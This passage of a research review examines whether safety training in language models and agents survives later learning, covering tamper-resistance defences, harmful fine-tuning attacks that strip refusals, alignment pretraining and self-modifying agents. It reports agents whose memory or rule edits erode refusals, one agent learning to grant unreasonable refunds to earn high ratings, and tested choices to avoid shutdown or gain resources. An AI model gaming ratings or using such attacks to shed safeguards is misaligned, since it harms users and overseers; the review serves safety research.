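Tamirisa and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The knowledge version produced the better results. They attacked the model trained with it using 26 kinds of fine-tuning, by default for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the attacks simulated in training. Afterwards the model answered 35.2% of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity correctly, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. The protective training had already lowered its general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack.

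The researchers compared simulated runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and with each increase the attacker's loss stayed high for longer. This is direct evidence that longer simulated runs can make protection last longer, at least for restricted knowledge and over lifetimes of up to 1,000 steps.

The results at 1,000 steps were less reliable than they first appeared. Another team, led by Xiangyu Qi, found that they changed with the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software fault that had limited their tests to orders also used in the simulated attacks. The tests had therefore repeated parts of the outer loop's training instead of sampling new lifetimes. With the fault corrected, protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that.

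Refusals held up much less well. The researchers fine-tuned the TAR model on harmful conversations in five ways, which works out to roughly 170 to 340 steps, and then gave it harmful requests designed to get past refusals. It complied with 63.9% of them, compared with 72.5% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, however, the TAR model was less safe than the original, complying with 31.4% of the requests compared with 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3.

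This did not show up in the simulated attacks. By the end of outer-loop training, the model almost always preferred refusals throughout the 64 simulated steps. The later tests lasted longer, used different harmful data and scored the replies the model wrote rather than its preference between two given replies. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it isn't clear how much simulating more steps would have helped on its own.

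The safeguard's durability depends on which attacks the outer loop simulates, as well as how long they last. One type of fine-tuning had broken an early version of the knowledge safeguard. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulations, accuracy on the restricted questions after 500 steps of it fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR can be repaired this way once somebody has found a weakness, but the repair is little evidence of how it would handle attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

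### Simulating a single step

Because simulating 64 steps is expensive, some methods simulate only one. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, train the released weights $w$ to minimize

$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The loss $f$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and $h$ is low when it readily produces harmful replies. The bracket is the amount by which one harmful training step of length $\alpha$ would lower $h$. Booster penalizes this reduction so that harmful fine-tuning will start slowly. Each update computes three gradients: one on refusals, one on harmful replies, and one on harmful replies after the simulated step. Like TAR, it doesn't differentiate through the simulated step's gradient, which would take a lot of compute.

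For a small step, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$, the step length times the steepness of the harmful loss. Booster therefore moves the model to weights where that loss is nearly flat, which can delay learning without preventing it. Suppose the weight lies near the top of a rounded ridge in the harmful loss, and each later training step multiplies its distance from the top by 1.01. Making the slope at release ten times gentler places the weight ten times closer to the top, so the attacker needs about 231 extra steps to move it equally far away.

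### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

Other defences let harmful fine-tuning succeed but are meant to make the resulting model useless. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy self-destruction and surveys three methods.

CTRAP simulates one harmful step, as Booster does, and then trains the altered copy to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. This is meant to make real harmful fine-tuning lead towards the same collapse. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and useful behaviour point in opposite directions, without simulating an attack. If these gradients are $g_h$ and $g_u$, a small harmful step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss on useful tasks by about $-\alpha\,g_h\cdot g_u$, which is an increase when the gradients oppose each other. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on unrelated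 subjects, so that learning to answer them properly should disrupt its ability to follow instructions in general.

For a robot, the equivalent would be a controller that stops working once further learning has removed its caution. That could be acceptable where a robot that doesn't work is harmless, but it creates a risk for honest users. TAR has a similar side effect. Models that resisted the attacks also lost general ability during them. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if harmful text accidentally gets into an ordinary user's data, the fine-tuned model may perform poorly.

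### Fifteen defences and a longer attack

Zloczower and colleagues classified fifteen defences and argued that each protects the model only against a limited version of future training, such as a small disturbance of the weights or a short simulated attack. Once the developer has released the weights, later training can exceed those limits.

They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful replies at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. At 21 points in each run, they measured general ability with 600 questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful a reply is to someone making a harmful request.

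In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in undefended models. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one reached 0.528.

Some runs went differently, as these examples at the highest learning rate show:

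| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Ability at release | Final ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations. VAA disturbs the weights instead and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. The attack left the Vaccine model more harmful and more capable than the one the developer had released. The collapse that CTRAP is designed to cause was mild, and harmfulness still rose to 0.521. The attack largely ruined the Qwen3 model trained with VAA, which then scored close to chance.

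VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, because the model's harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defence lowered Zephyr's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Since StrongREJECT measures how useful a harmful reply is, part of the low harmfulness score may reflect a weaker model rather than durable refusal. Zloczower and colleagues point out that even this defence might fail under a longer attack.

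The 72 runs come from 24 defended models, which the researchers attacked with the same harmful examples in the same order, so the runs are not 72 independent lifetimes. The consistency across models and methods is still strong evidence that these defences don't withstand prolonged, deliberate attempts to remove them.

The study is weaker evidence about outer loops. Only two of the six defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate later training, and each simulates a single step. The other four disturb the model or tie harmful behaviour to useful behaviour in some other way. The researchers included TAR in their classification but did not test it. The study therefore shows that simulating one step gives little protection over thousands of steps of training, but it does not show how much simulating 64 or more steps would add.

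### Tests inside and outside the simulated range

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) independently tested TAR. It subjected 21 models to nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 configurations and reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, whether or not the model had a defence.

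The TAR model released by Tamirisa and colleagues did somewhat better than the undefended original, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower, but before any tampering it answered only 18% of the general questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of its answers were in the wrong format, but it scored only 24% even with a grader that allowed for this. As with VAA on Zephyr, loss of ability could explain some of the apparent safety.

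Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. Against deliberate attacks, Booster and SDD made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two.

A further experiment comes closest to comparing lifetimes inside and outside the simulated range. The researchers tuned the settings of Booster and a variant of TAR against a weakened attack, which had at most 64 steps and only a small share of harmful data. Tuning lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for the TAR variant on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

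So these methods can protect a model against roughly the amount of training they were designed for. However, the full attack was both longer and used a larger share of harmful data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The pattern still fits a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

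### A defence that survived 100 passes

In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) report a very different result. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of news classification and disguised harmful requests. After 20, 50 and 100 passes through the data, their defended model produced harmful replies to 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.4% of such requests. With Booster, the figures were 59.4%, 67.6% and 71.2%. One hundred passes was about 10,000 steps, three times as many as Zloczower and colleagues used, although most of the training data was harmless. The defended model still classified 85% of the news items correctly.

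Jiang and Pan's MetaDefense uses ordinary supervised training to teach the model to label requests and partly written replies as harmful or harmless. Despite its name, it involves no meta-learning, since it has no outer loop and simulates no later training. When a request arrives, the provider's software adds a short question about whether it is harmful, and returns a refusal if the model assigns "harmful" the higher probability. Otherwise the model starts to reply, and the software interrupts at intervals to repeat the question for the text so far. These checks are more frequent when the model's answers are less certain.

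This defence probably lasted for two reasons. The later fine-tuning data contained no examples of the labelling task, so training had little reason to change the model's verdicts. The software also always puts the question to the model and acts on the answer, so that part of the defence is a fixed reflex, though it still depends on what the weights have learned. In one test, a larger Llama model gave harmful replies to 71.2% of requests without the labelling training and 0.2% with it.

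The defence also has the weaknesses of a reflex. It works only while the provider runs the checks, so it cannot protect a model whose weights are public. It may also hide a decline in the model's own tendency to refuse. Jiang and Pan did not report how the model behaved with the checks switched off after 100 passes, and that tendency may have largely disappeared by then. The 100-pass test covered one small model, one task and one disguise. With a different disguise, the same model produced harmful replies to 11.1% of requests after the standard 20 passes.

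### Ordinary learning is a different test

Someone trying to remove refusals deliberately chooses training data that directly opposes them, whereas a company fine-tuning a model to sort customer complaints does not. Refusals that collapse under an attack might therefore last through years of ordinary use, but the failures described so far don't show whether they would.

Some results suggest that ordinary learning does little damage to safeguards. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model that had received standard refusal training. Fine-tuning on harmful data made it far more harmful, but fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews hardly changed its harmfulness, even though no outer loop had prepared the model for further training. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their knowledge-restricted models on economics texts. Accuracy on economics questions rose by four or five percentage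 points, while accuracy on the restricted questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1% in biology and fell slightly in chemistry.

TamperBench found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after two forms of such training, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. The researchers searched many configurations for the most harmful outcome, so 0.35 is not typical of ordinary use. It does show that users can seriously weaken a model's refusals without training it on any harmful examples.

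Of the ready-made defended models, Hossain and colleagues single out CRL, which scored 0.26, for improvement under harmless fine-tuning. CRL reshapes the model's internal activations and does not simulate later training. Against deliberate attacks, it did no better than the undefended model. A defence can therefore help during ordinary learning while giving no protection against deliberate removal, and researchers who test only for removal would miss that benefit.

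A model can also appear to have lost its refusals when they never covered the request. Jiang and Pan took a Llama-2 model defended by Booster and fine-tuned it only on news classification. It then gave harmful replies to 76.4% of harmful requests disguised in an unfamiliar way. When they instead mixed undisguised harmful examples into the same task, a model with the same defence gave harmful replies to only 3.0% of undisguised requests. News classification alone is unlikely to have erased the refusals, since training that included harmful examples left them almost intact. More likely, the refusals had never generalized to disguised requests, though the researchers would have had to test the model before fine-tuning to be sure.

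The robot's shortcut through a hazard zone falls between harmless data and deliberate removal, because the robot is rewarded for being less cautious although nobody intends to remove its caution. A language model might similarly learn from users who rate it highly for helping with requests it should have refused. None of these studies tested this kind of learning over a long series of tasks. TAR's version for refusals and Booster both simulated only training on harmful replies, so neither method's outer loop trained the model to keep refusing while it learned something useful.

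## Dispositions set in pretraining, and agents that go on changing themselves

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, is one long learning run rather than a search over learners, and no outer loop scores how the model behaves after further training. But it also produces the starting weights for later training, and developers can use it to build a safety disposition into them. It is therefore a useful comparison with the defences that simulate fine-tuning, which adjust a finished model fairly briefly. If a disposition learned over hundreds of billions of tokens lasts much longer than one added by those defences, refusals may fade because developers add them late, and not because starting weights preserve dispositions poorly.

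### Reading about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on about 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. The training data differed in its coverage of AI. One model got the ordinary mixture, and another got a version from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two got the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

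The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI to avoid shutdown, for example, or to gain resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the rest. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
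|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training: two passes through 2.15 million conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Both sets included safety examples. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model that had read about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 25 points, compared with 36 before post-training, but the earlier tests did not use that prompt.

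This was a mild test of persistence, because the post-training did little to oppose the good disposition. Its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the synthetic documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. The gap narrowed because the ordinary model improved. The model trained on text about misaligned AI began as the worst of the four, but after post-training it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't make a disposition last.

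The study is also limited by having only one training run per condition and no reinforcement learning in post-training. Tice and colleagues also found that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

### Whether an early start matters

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, which worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model given them late chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout, which saw about ten times as many.

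Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different answer. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the preceding passage in light of a written constitution. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with these reflections from the first token, only in midtraining, in both stages or not at all, then gave every model the same post-training.

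Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining followed the constitution more closely and more often chose the safer action in moral dilemmas that their training had never targeted. Models trained on the reflections only in midtraining did no better on those dilemmas than models trained without the reflections. Midtraining was enough, however, for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

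One experiment shows that part of the disposition came from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining still cited the missing articles 21% as often as they did after full post-training, whereas ordinary models never cited them.

The two studies may disagree because their tests differ. Tice and colleagues' documents covered the kinds of choice that their questions posed, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were less like anything in the reflections. Starting early might matter more when a disposition has to generalize further. Scale could also matter. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting at the first token instead of in midtraining was about 4 points for a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, and 19 points for the larger model.

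A third result suggests that what a model learns matters more than when it learns it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on safety-related text and one ordinary. Both received the same safety post-training, but the first kept its safety much better when the researchers then fine-tuned both on school mathematics. The researchers next had another copy of the ordinary model write its own replies to safety prompts, and trained it to match the safety-pretrained model's next-token probabilities at each point in those replies. After the same mathematics training, the attack success rate rose by 5.00 points for this copy and by 11.58 points for the ordinary model with safety post-training alone, so the copy had gained much of its robustness after pretraining.

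### Sixty thousand chemistry examples

Minder and colleagues then tested persistence directly by training each finished model on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry, none of which were designed to remove its values or refusals.

After the chemistry training, every model followed the constitution less well and chose risky actions in the dilemmas more often, but those trained on the reflections from the first token kept their lead on both tests. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and starting the reflections early gave no clear protection against this. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, 5% as many as the chemistry examples, the success rate returned to about 2% for every model, and most of the loss in values disappeared too.

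The size of the loss in values is uncertain because the testing method changed. The chemistry-trained models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to start each answer for them, which they hadn't done before. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, since all of them took the same test.

A lasting lead is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the one-weight model, two learners that start at different distances from a new optimum both move towards it, and the one that started further away stays further away. It therefore keeps more of the old disposition at every step, even as that disposition disappears. To show that early values decay more slowly, the researchers would have needed to measure the gap after several amounts of chemistry training.

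Other tests support the distinction between values and refusals. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing from the models' activations, jailbreak resistance broke down in every model, but the models with the early start still made better choices than the others. However, these were multiple-choice tests, and a model can recognise the right option and still help with a harmful request.

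### Why ignorance lasts longer

The most durable safeguard in this group of studies was filtering the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still performed poorly on questions about that subject after being fine-tuned on it for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. Their performance also stayed poor after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining.

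The comparison with refusals is misleading, because a model that refuses a request may still have the ability to fulfil it. Fine-tuning then only has to change when the model uses that ability, and a few examples may be enough. A model pretrained on filtered data has to learn the subject, fact by fact. This difference may help explain why TAR protected restricted knowledge better than it protected refusals.

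Lacking knowledge also doesn't make a model unwilling to help. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it and did well. And many harmful acts need no special knowledge. The robot among hazard zones must know how to move to reach its goal, and the same knowledge lets it enter a hazard.

A model may even infer what the filter removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. They classed statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, because a patient may need them, and statements telling a reader which drug would cause heart failure as harmful. They removed the harmful statements and trained a small model on the rest. After harmless fine-tuning, 43.2% of attempts to obtain the harmful answers succeeded, because the model could reverse the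 facts it had learned. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought the rate close to zero but cut accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%.

Their own method kept the acceptable facts and inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each stretch of text. After the same fine-tuning, only 2.2% of attempts succeeded, and accuracy on safe questions was 75%. This comes closer to a disposition, because the model has the facts but avoids using them harmfully. But the researchers also added the verdicts to the post-training data, so the result doesn't isolate what pretraining contributed.

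### Later training by random search

The later training discussed so far uses gradients. Evolution strategies, which Najarro and Risi used as an outer loop to find plasticity rules, can also change a language model's weights directly, as a form of lifetime learning. The update works as it did in their study, except that the program adds the noise to the model's own weights $\theta$ and standardizes the scores of the $N$ noisy copies before taking a step of size $\alpha$. The method needs less memory than gradient training, which makes it attractive for models that keep learning in use.

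*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to favour those that score above the group's average. Both methods reached similar accuracy when used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 arithmetic puzzles. With evolution strategies, performance on an older test of common sense kept falling after the puzzle score had levelled off, and ended about 10% below its best, while with GRPO it stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO.

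Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain most of this distance as a random walk. If a weight has no effect on the task, its noise is unrelated to the scores, and each update moves it in a random direction with variance $\alpha^2/N$. Over $T$ updates and $d$ such weights, the expected squared distance is

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}.$$

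Their model had about 4 billion weights, and they used $\alpha=0.00075$ and $N=30$. With these values, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. Nearly all the movement was therefore random. GRPO reached similar accuracy while moving a distance of only 1 to 2.

The model forgets more the longer it trains with evolution strategies. When Hoy and colleagues trained it on four tasks in a row, it kept earlier skills reasonably well with 100 updates per task, but those skills declined clearly with 300. Even with 100, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, while with GRPO it rose by 0.8. But performance on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

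Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that moving the weights a long way has to cause forgetting. In their runs, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet average accuracy on five tasks outside the training data fell by at most half a point in any of three models. They could also undo most of the small weight changes without losing the gains on the trained task. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. That is plausible for Abdi and colleagues' single model and task, but the question remains open because Ba and colleagues trained on only one task at a time and did not repeat the four-task sequence.

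These three comparisons tested knowledge, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, which are poor substitutes for a measure of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes how ten harmful examples rapidly damaged the internal structure behind a model's refusals, and concludes that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss. One of Ba and colleagues' main measures also counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. That standard is too lenient for safety, because a model that gives one harmful answer in 32 attempts isn't safe.

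The closest evidence on safety is in *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that random noise in the weights can substantially weaken a model's safety training. A long random walk might do the same, but none of these studies tested that. Liu, Wu and colleagues also found that a few updates based on randomly perturbed copies of a model can make its safety more robust. They scored the copies on safety, whereas Abdi and colleagues scored theirs only on arithmetic. Random search can therefore protect a disposition if the copies are scored on it.

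### Agents that rewrite their own parts

Developers choose the data for fine-tuning, but some agents generate their own experience and decide what to keep from it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for safety losses in agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow to handle a task). They call such a loss *misevolution*.

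| What changed | Model | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |
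| Tools | Eight models, averaged | Unsafe creation or reuse of a tool | not measured | 65.5% |

Shao and colleagues tested models that had updated their own weights by training on tasks they generated themselves, mostly coding problems. Scores on standard safety tests fell in all of them, even though the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two models that the researchers followed over 200 training steps. However, several of the models were built from base models that had not had the usual safety post-training, so their results provide little evidence about whether a strong safety disposition would last. A separate computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

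The memory result is more striking because the agent's weights never changed. The agent had solved software problems for three rounds and written down strategies that worked. With those notes in its prompt, it refused barely half of the harmful requests. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether unrelated notes of the same length would have a similar effect, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in refusals was due to what the agent had learned.

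Memory can also cause sudden changes that a short test would miss. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The optimized workflow became unsafe through a step that looked harmless. It produced three answers and kept the best, which tended to be the most detailed. For a request to write malicious code, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

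The tools figure shows that agents often wrote tools with security holes, or used sound ones carelessly, when a later task called for more care. It doesn't show a decline, since there was no earlier measurement to compare it with.

### Attributing failures to self-modification

An agent may act differently on two attempts at the same task, so comparing its behavior before and after it changes can't show that the change caused a particular failure. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each agent beside a copy that can't modify itself.

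Their agents work as personal assistants in a simulated workspace with the emails, calendar, finances and health records of a fictional person. An agent first works through ordinary tasks, receives feedback and may rewrite one part of itself: its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools. Its weights stay fixed. The researchers then switch self-modification off and give both twins new tasks that they can complete safely. A language model judges whether each answer is safe and, if not, whether an earlier change led to the failure.

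The modified agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests. Their unmodified twins failed none, because the researchers searched for tests that the unmodified twin passed and the modified agent failed. It is fairer to count every candidate test from that search, and by that count the modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%).

That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but any single failure is still hard to explain. In 514 cases only the modified agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. If self-modification never prevented a failure, chance would account for about 242 cases in each direction, and self-modification would explain the rest of the 514, roughly half. That share may be too high, because the search kept revising tests towards the result the researchers were looking for.

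In one failure, an agent built a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Other agents wrote rules containing words like "always" or "in all future tasks", which overrode a safety instruction at the top of the same file. In such cases the original disposition was still in the weights, and often in the instructions too. The agent had learned a useful rule for one situation and applied it in others where it did harm.

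On the 720 tests, the modified agents also completed more tasks than their twins, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. The agents received feedback on task completion but not on safety, so a change that raised completion while reducing safety looked like an improvement, which is why an agent would keep it.

Shao and colleagues used research agents, safety benchmarks and, in some memory tests, experiences written by the researchers. Das and colleagues searched a simulation for failures. The two studies' results show that self-modification can weaken safety without an attacker, but neither study examined deployed agents, and the percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in use.

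### Strength, overlap or rehearsal

These studies suggest three things that might keep a disposition in place: how strong it is at the start, how little it overlaps with later learning, and whether the learner keeps practising it.

Starting with a stronger safety disposition helps, but the evidence for this is limited. The models with the early start kept their lead through the chemistry training, and the safety-pretrained model held up better under mathematics training than the ordinary one. But a near-perfect score at the start did not guarantee that the disposition would last. The coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it gained a memory and 54.4% afterwards.

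The overlap between new learning and a safety disposition also matters, but a task's subject is a poor guide to it. Chemistry lessons greatly weakened the models' resistance to harmful requests, even though chemistry has little to do with refusing them. The relevant overlap is in the weights or, for an agent with fixed weights, in the instructions and notes that compete to control its next action, so an engineer can't judge it by reading the training data.

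Rehearsal has the best direct evidence, since a small share of old safety examples almost completely prevented the loss of jailbreak resistance. The one-weight model suggests why so few were enough. If each chemistry example pulled against refusal as strongly as each safety example pulled towards it, a 5% share of safety data would preserve only about 5% of the disposition. Almost all of it survived, so the pull against refusal must have been weak. A weak pull can still erase a disposition over many steps if nothing opposes it, but a slightly stronger pull in the other direction can preserve the disposition. The same 5% might achieve little when the new task rewards harm, as with a robot that gets more reward for cutting through a hazard zone.

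Repairing models afterwards worked less well. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model brief safety training, its score on a safety test rose from 59.5% to 62.75% but stayed below its level before self-training. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. The models were different and the remedies much lighter, so these results don't prove that prevention is easier than repair.

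A designer can penalize change instead of rehearsing. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) proposes this for an agent's workflow, skills, weights and memory, to preserve abilities rather than safety. At each stage the agent minimizes its loss on the new task plus a penalty for departing from its *previous* version. If the penalty in the one-weight model is nine times as strong as the task loss, the weight keeps 90% of its distance from the new optimum at each stage. But each new penalty applies to departures from the latest position, so after 20 stages only 12% of the original distance remains. A penalty for departing from the original version would keep the weight at 90% of that distance, however many stages followed.

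Rehearsal and penalties both depend on something outside the disposition to keep applying them for as long as learning continues. A developer who fine-tunes a model can do this. But an agent that chooses its own training data or edits its own instructions might drop the safety examples because they don't raise its task score, unless the designer puts them where the agent can't change them.

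## Biological evolution as evidence, and the dispute over what it shows

Animals have been learning from inherited starting points for hundreds of millions of years. Natural selection acts as the outer loop, changing what each generation inherits according to the offspring that animals leave over their lifetimes. Within that loop, each animal learns throughout its life. Many animals also inherit something close to a safety prior, because they avoid predators they have never met. But this prior protects the animal itself, and selection has acted on harm to others only where that harm affected the survival of the animal's own genes.

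### Rodents and the smell of predators

Laboratory mice and rats avoid the smell of predators that neither they nor their recent ancestors have encountered. *The smell of fear*, a 2015 review, explains that this response requires no learning. Researchers often test it with a single molecule from a predator's urine or droppings, such as TMT, which comes from fox droppings. A single molecule acts on fewer receptors than a natural smell does, according to the review. The most widely used strain of laboratory mouse dates from 1921 and still avoids TMT, so the disposition has lasted about a century in cages.

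The avoidance depends on particular sensors. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *CD20/MS4A1 is a mammalian olfactory receptor*, tested mice that lacked a family of 17 receptor genes. These mice still avoided TMT but ignored a compound from ferret urine that ordinary mice avoid. Deleting just one of the 17 genes also removed the avoidance of the ferret compound. This inherited fear is much like a robot's reflex to a low range-finder reading because it depends on a sensor that every animal has from birth.

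A sensor can protect against unfamiliar predators if it responds to something predators share. In *The olfactory hole-board test in rats* (2015), rats avoided holes containing urine from a puma or a mona monkey but not from an elk. The cue may have been 2-phenylethylamine (PEA), which is abundant in the urine of large cats. Rats come from Asia and pumas from the Americas, so few of these rats' ancestors could have encountered a puma. If PEA was the cue, the disposition generalized correctly to a new hazard.

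Other results are less reassuring. In *Fear effects on bank voles* (2022), voles avoided food near PEA but were attracted to the fox odor TMT, even though foxes hunt voles. In *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food*, a 2018 field study, wild rats in a familiar habitat did not avoid predator scents. Perhaps they had learned that the place was safe. But because wild rats have unknown histories, we can't tell from this result whether experience had weakened an inborn fear or the fear had never been strong.

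### What experience does to an inborn fear

A thirsty mouse can face much the same choice as a robot with a rewarding shortcut through a hazard zone. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior*, Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues (2024) put mice in a box with two water ports, one smelling of TMT, a fox odor, and the other of a scent mice like. When both ports supplied equal water, the mice preferred the pleasant-smelling one. The researchers then supplied water ten times as fast at the fox-scented port, and swapped the smells between the ports every day so the mice couldn't rely on location. After three days, about half the mice spent at least one and a half times as long at the fox-scented port as at the other, and after six days, 83% did.

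The mice still preferred the fox-scented port in tests without water, so learning had overridden the inborn preference in their behaviour. But when the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps update the value an animal assigns to things, the mice shifted back towards the pleasant scent. Silencing the region by a different method in other mice gave the same result, so the inborn preference had survived the learning. Each group had only five to eight mice, and the test offered a choice between two smells, so the shift may reflect a renewed liking for the pleasant scent as much as a renewed fear of foxes.

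A separate group smelled TMT for five days without a water reward and avoided it as much afterwards as before. Harmless exposure alone did not reduce the fear, at least in adult mice over a few days.

This is stronger evidence that an overridden disposition can be recovered than that it still protects the learner. A mouse that drinks where it smells a fox is in danger even if its fear survives somewhere in its brain. The researchers could recover the fear because the learned preference depended on a brain region they could switch off. An artificial network that stores old and new behaviour in the same weights may have no separate part to switch off.

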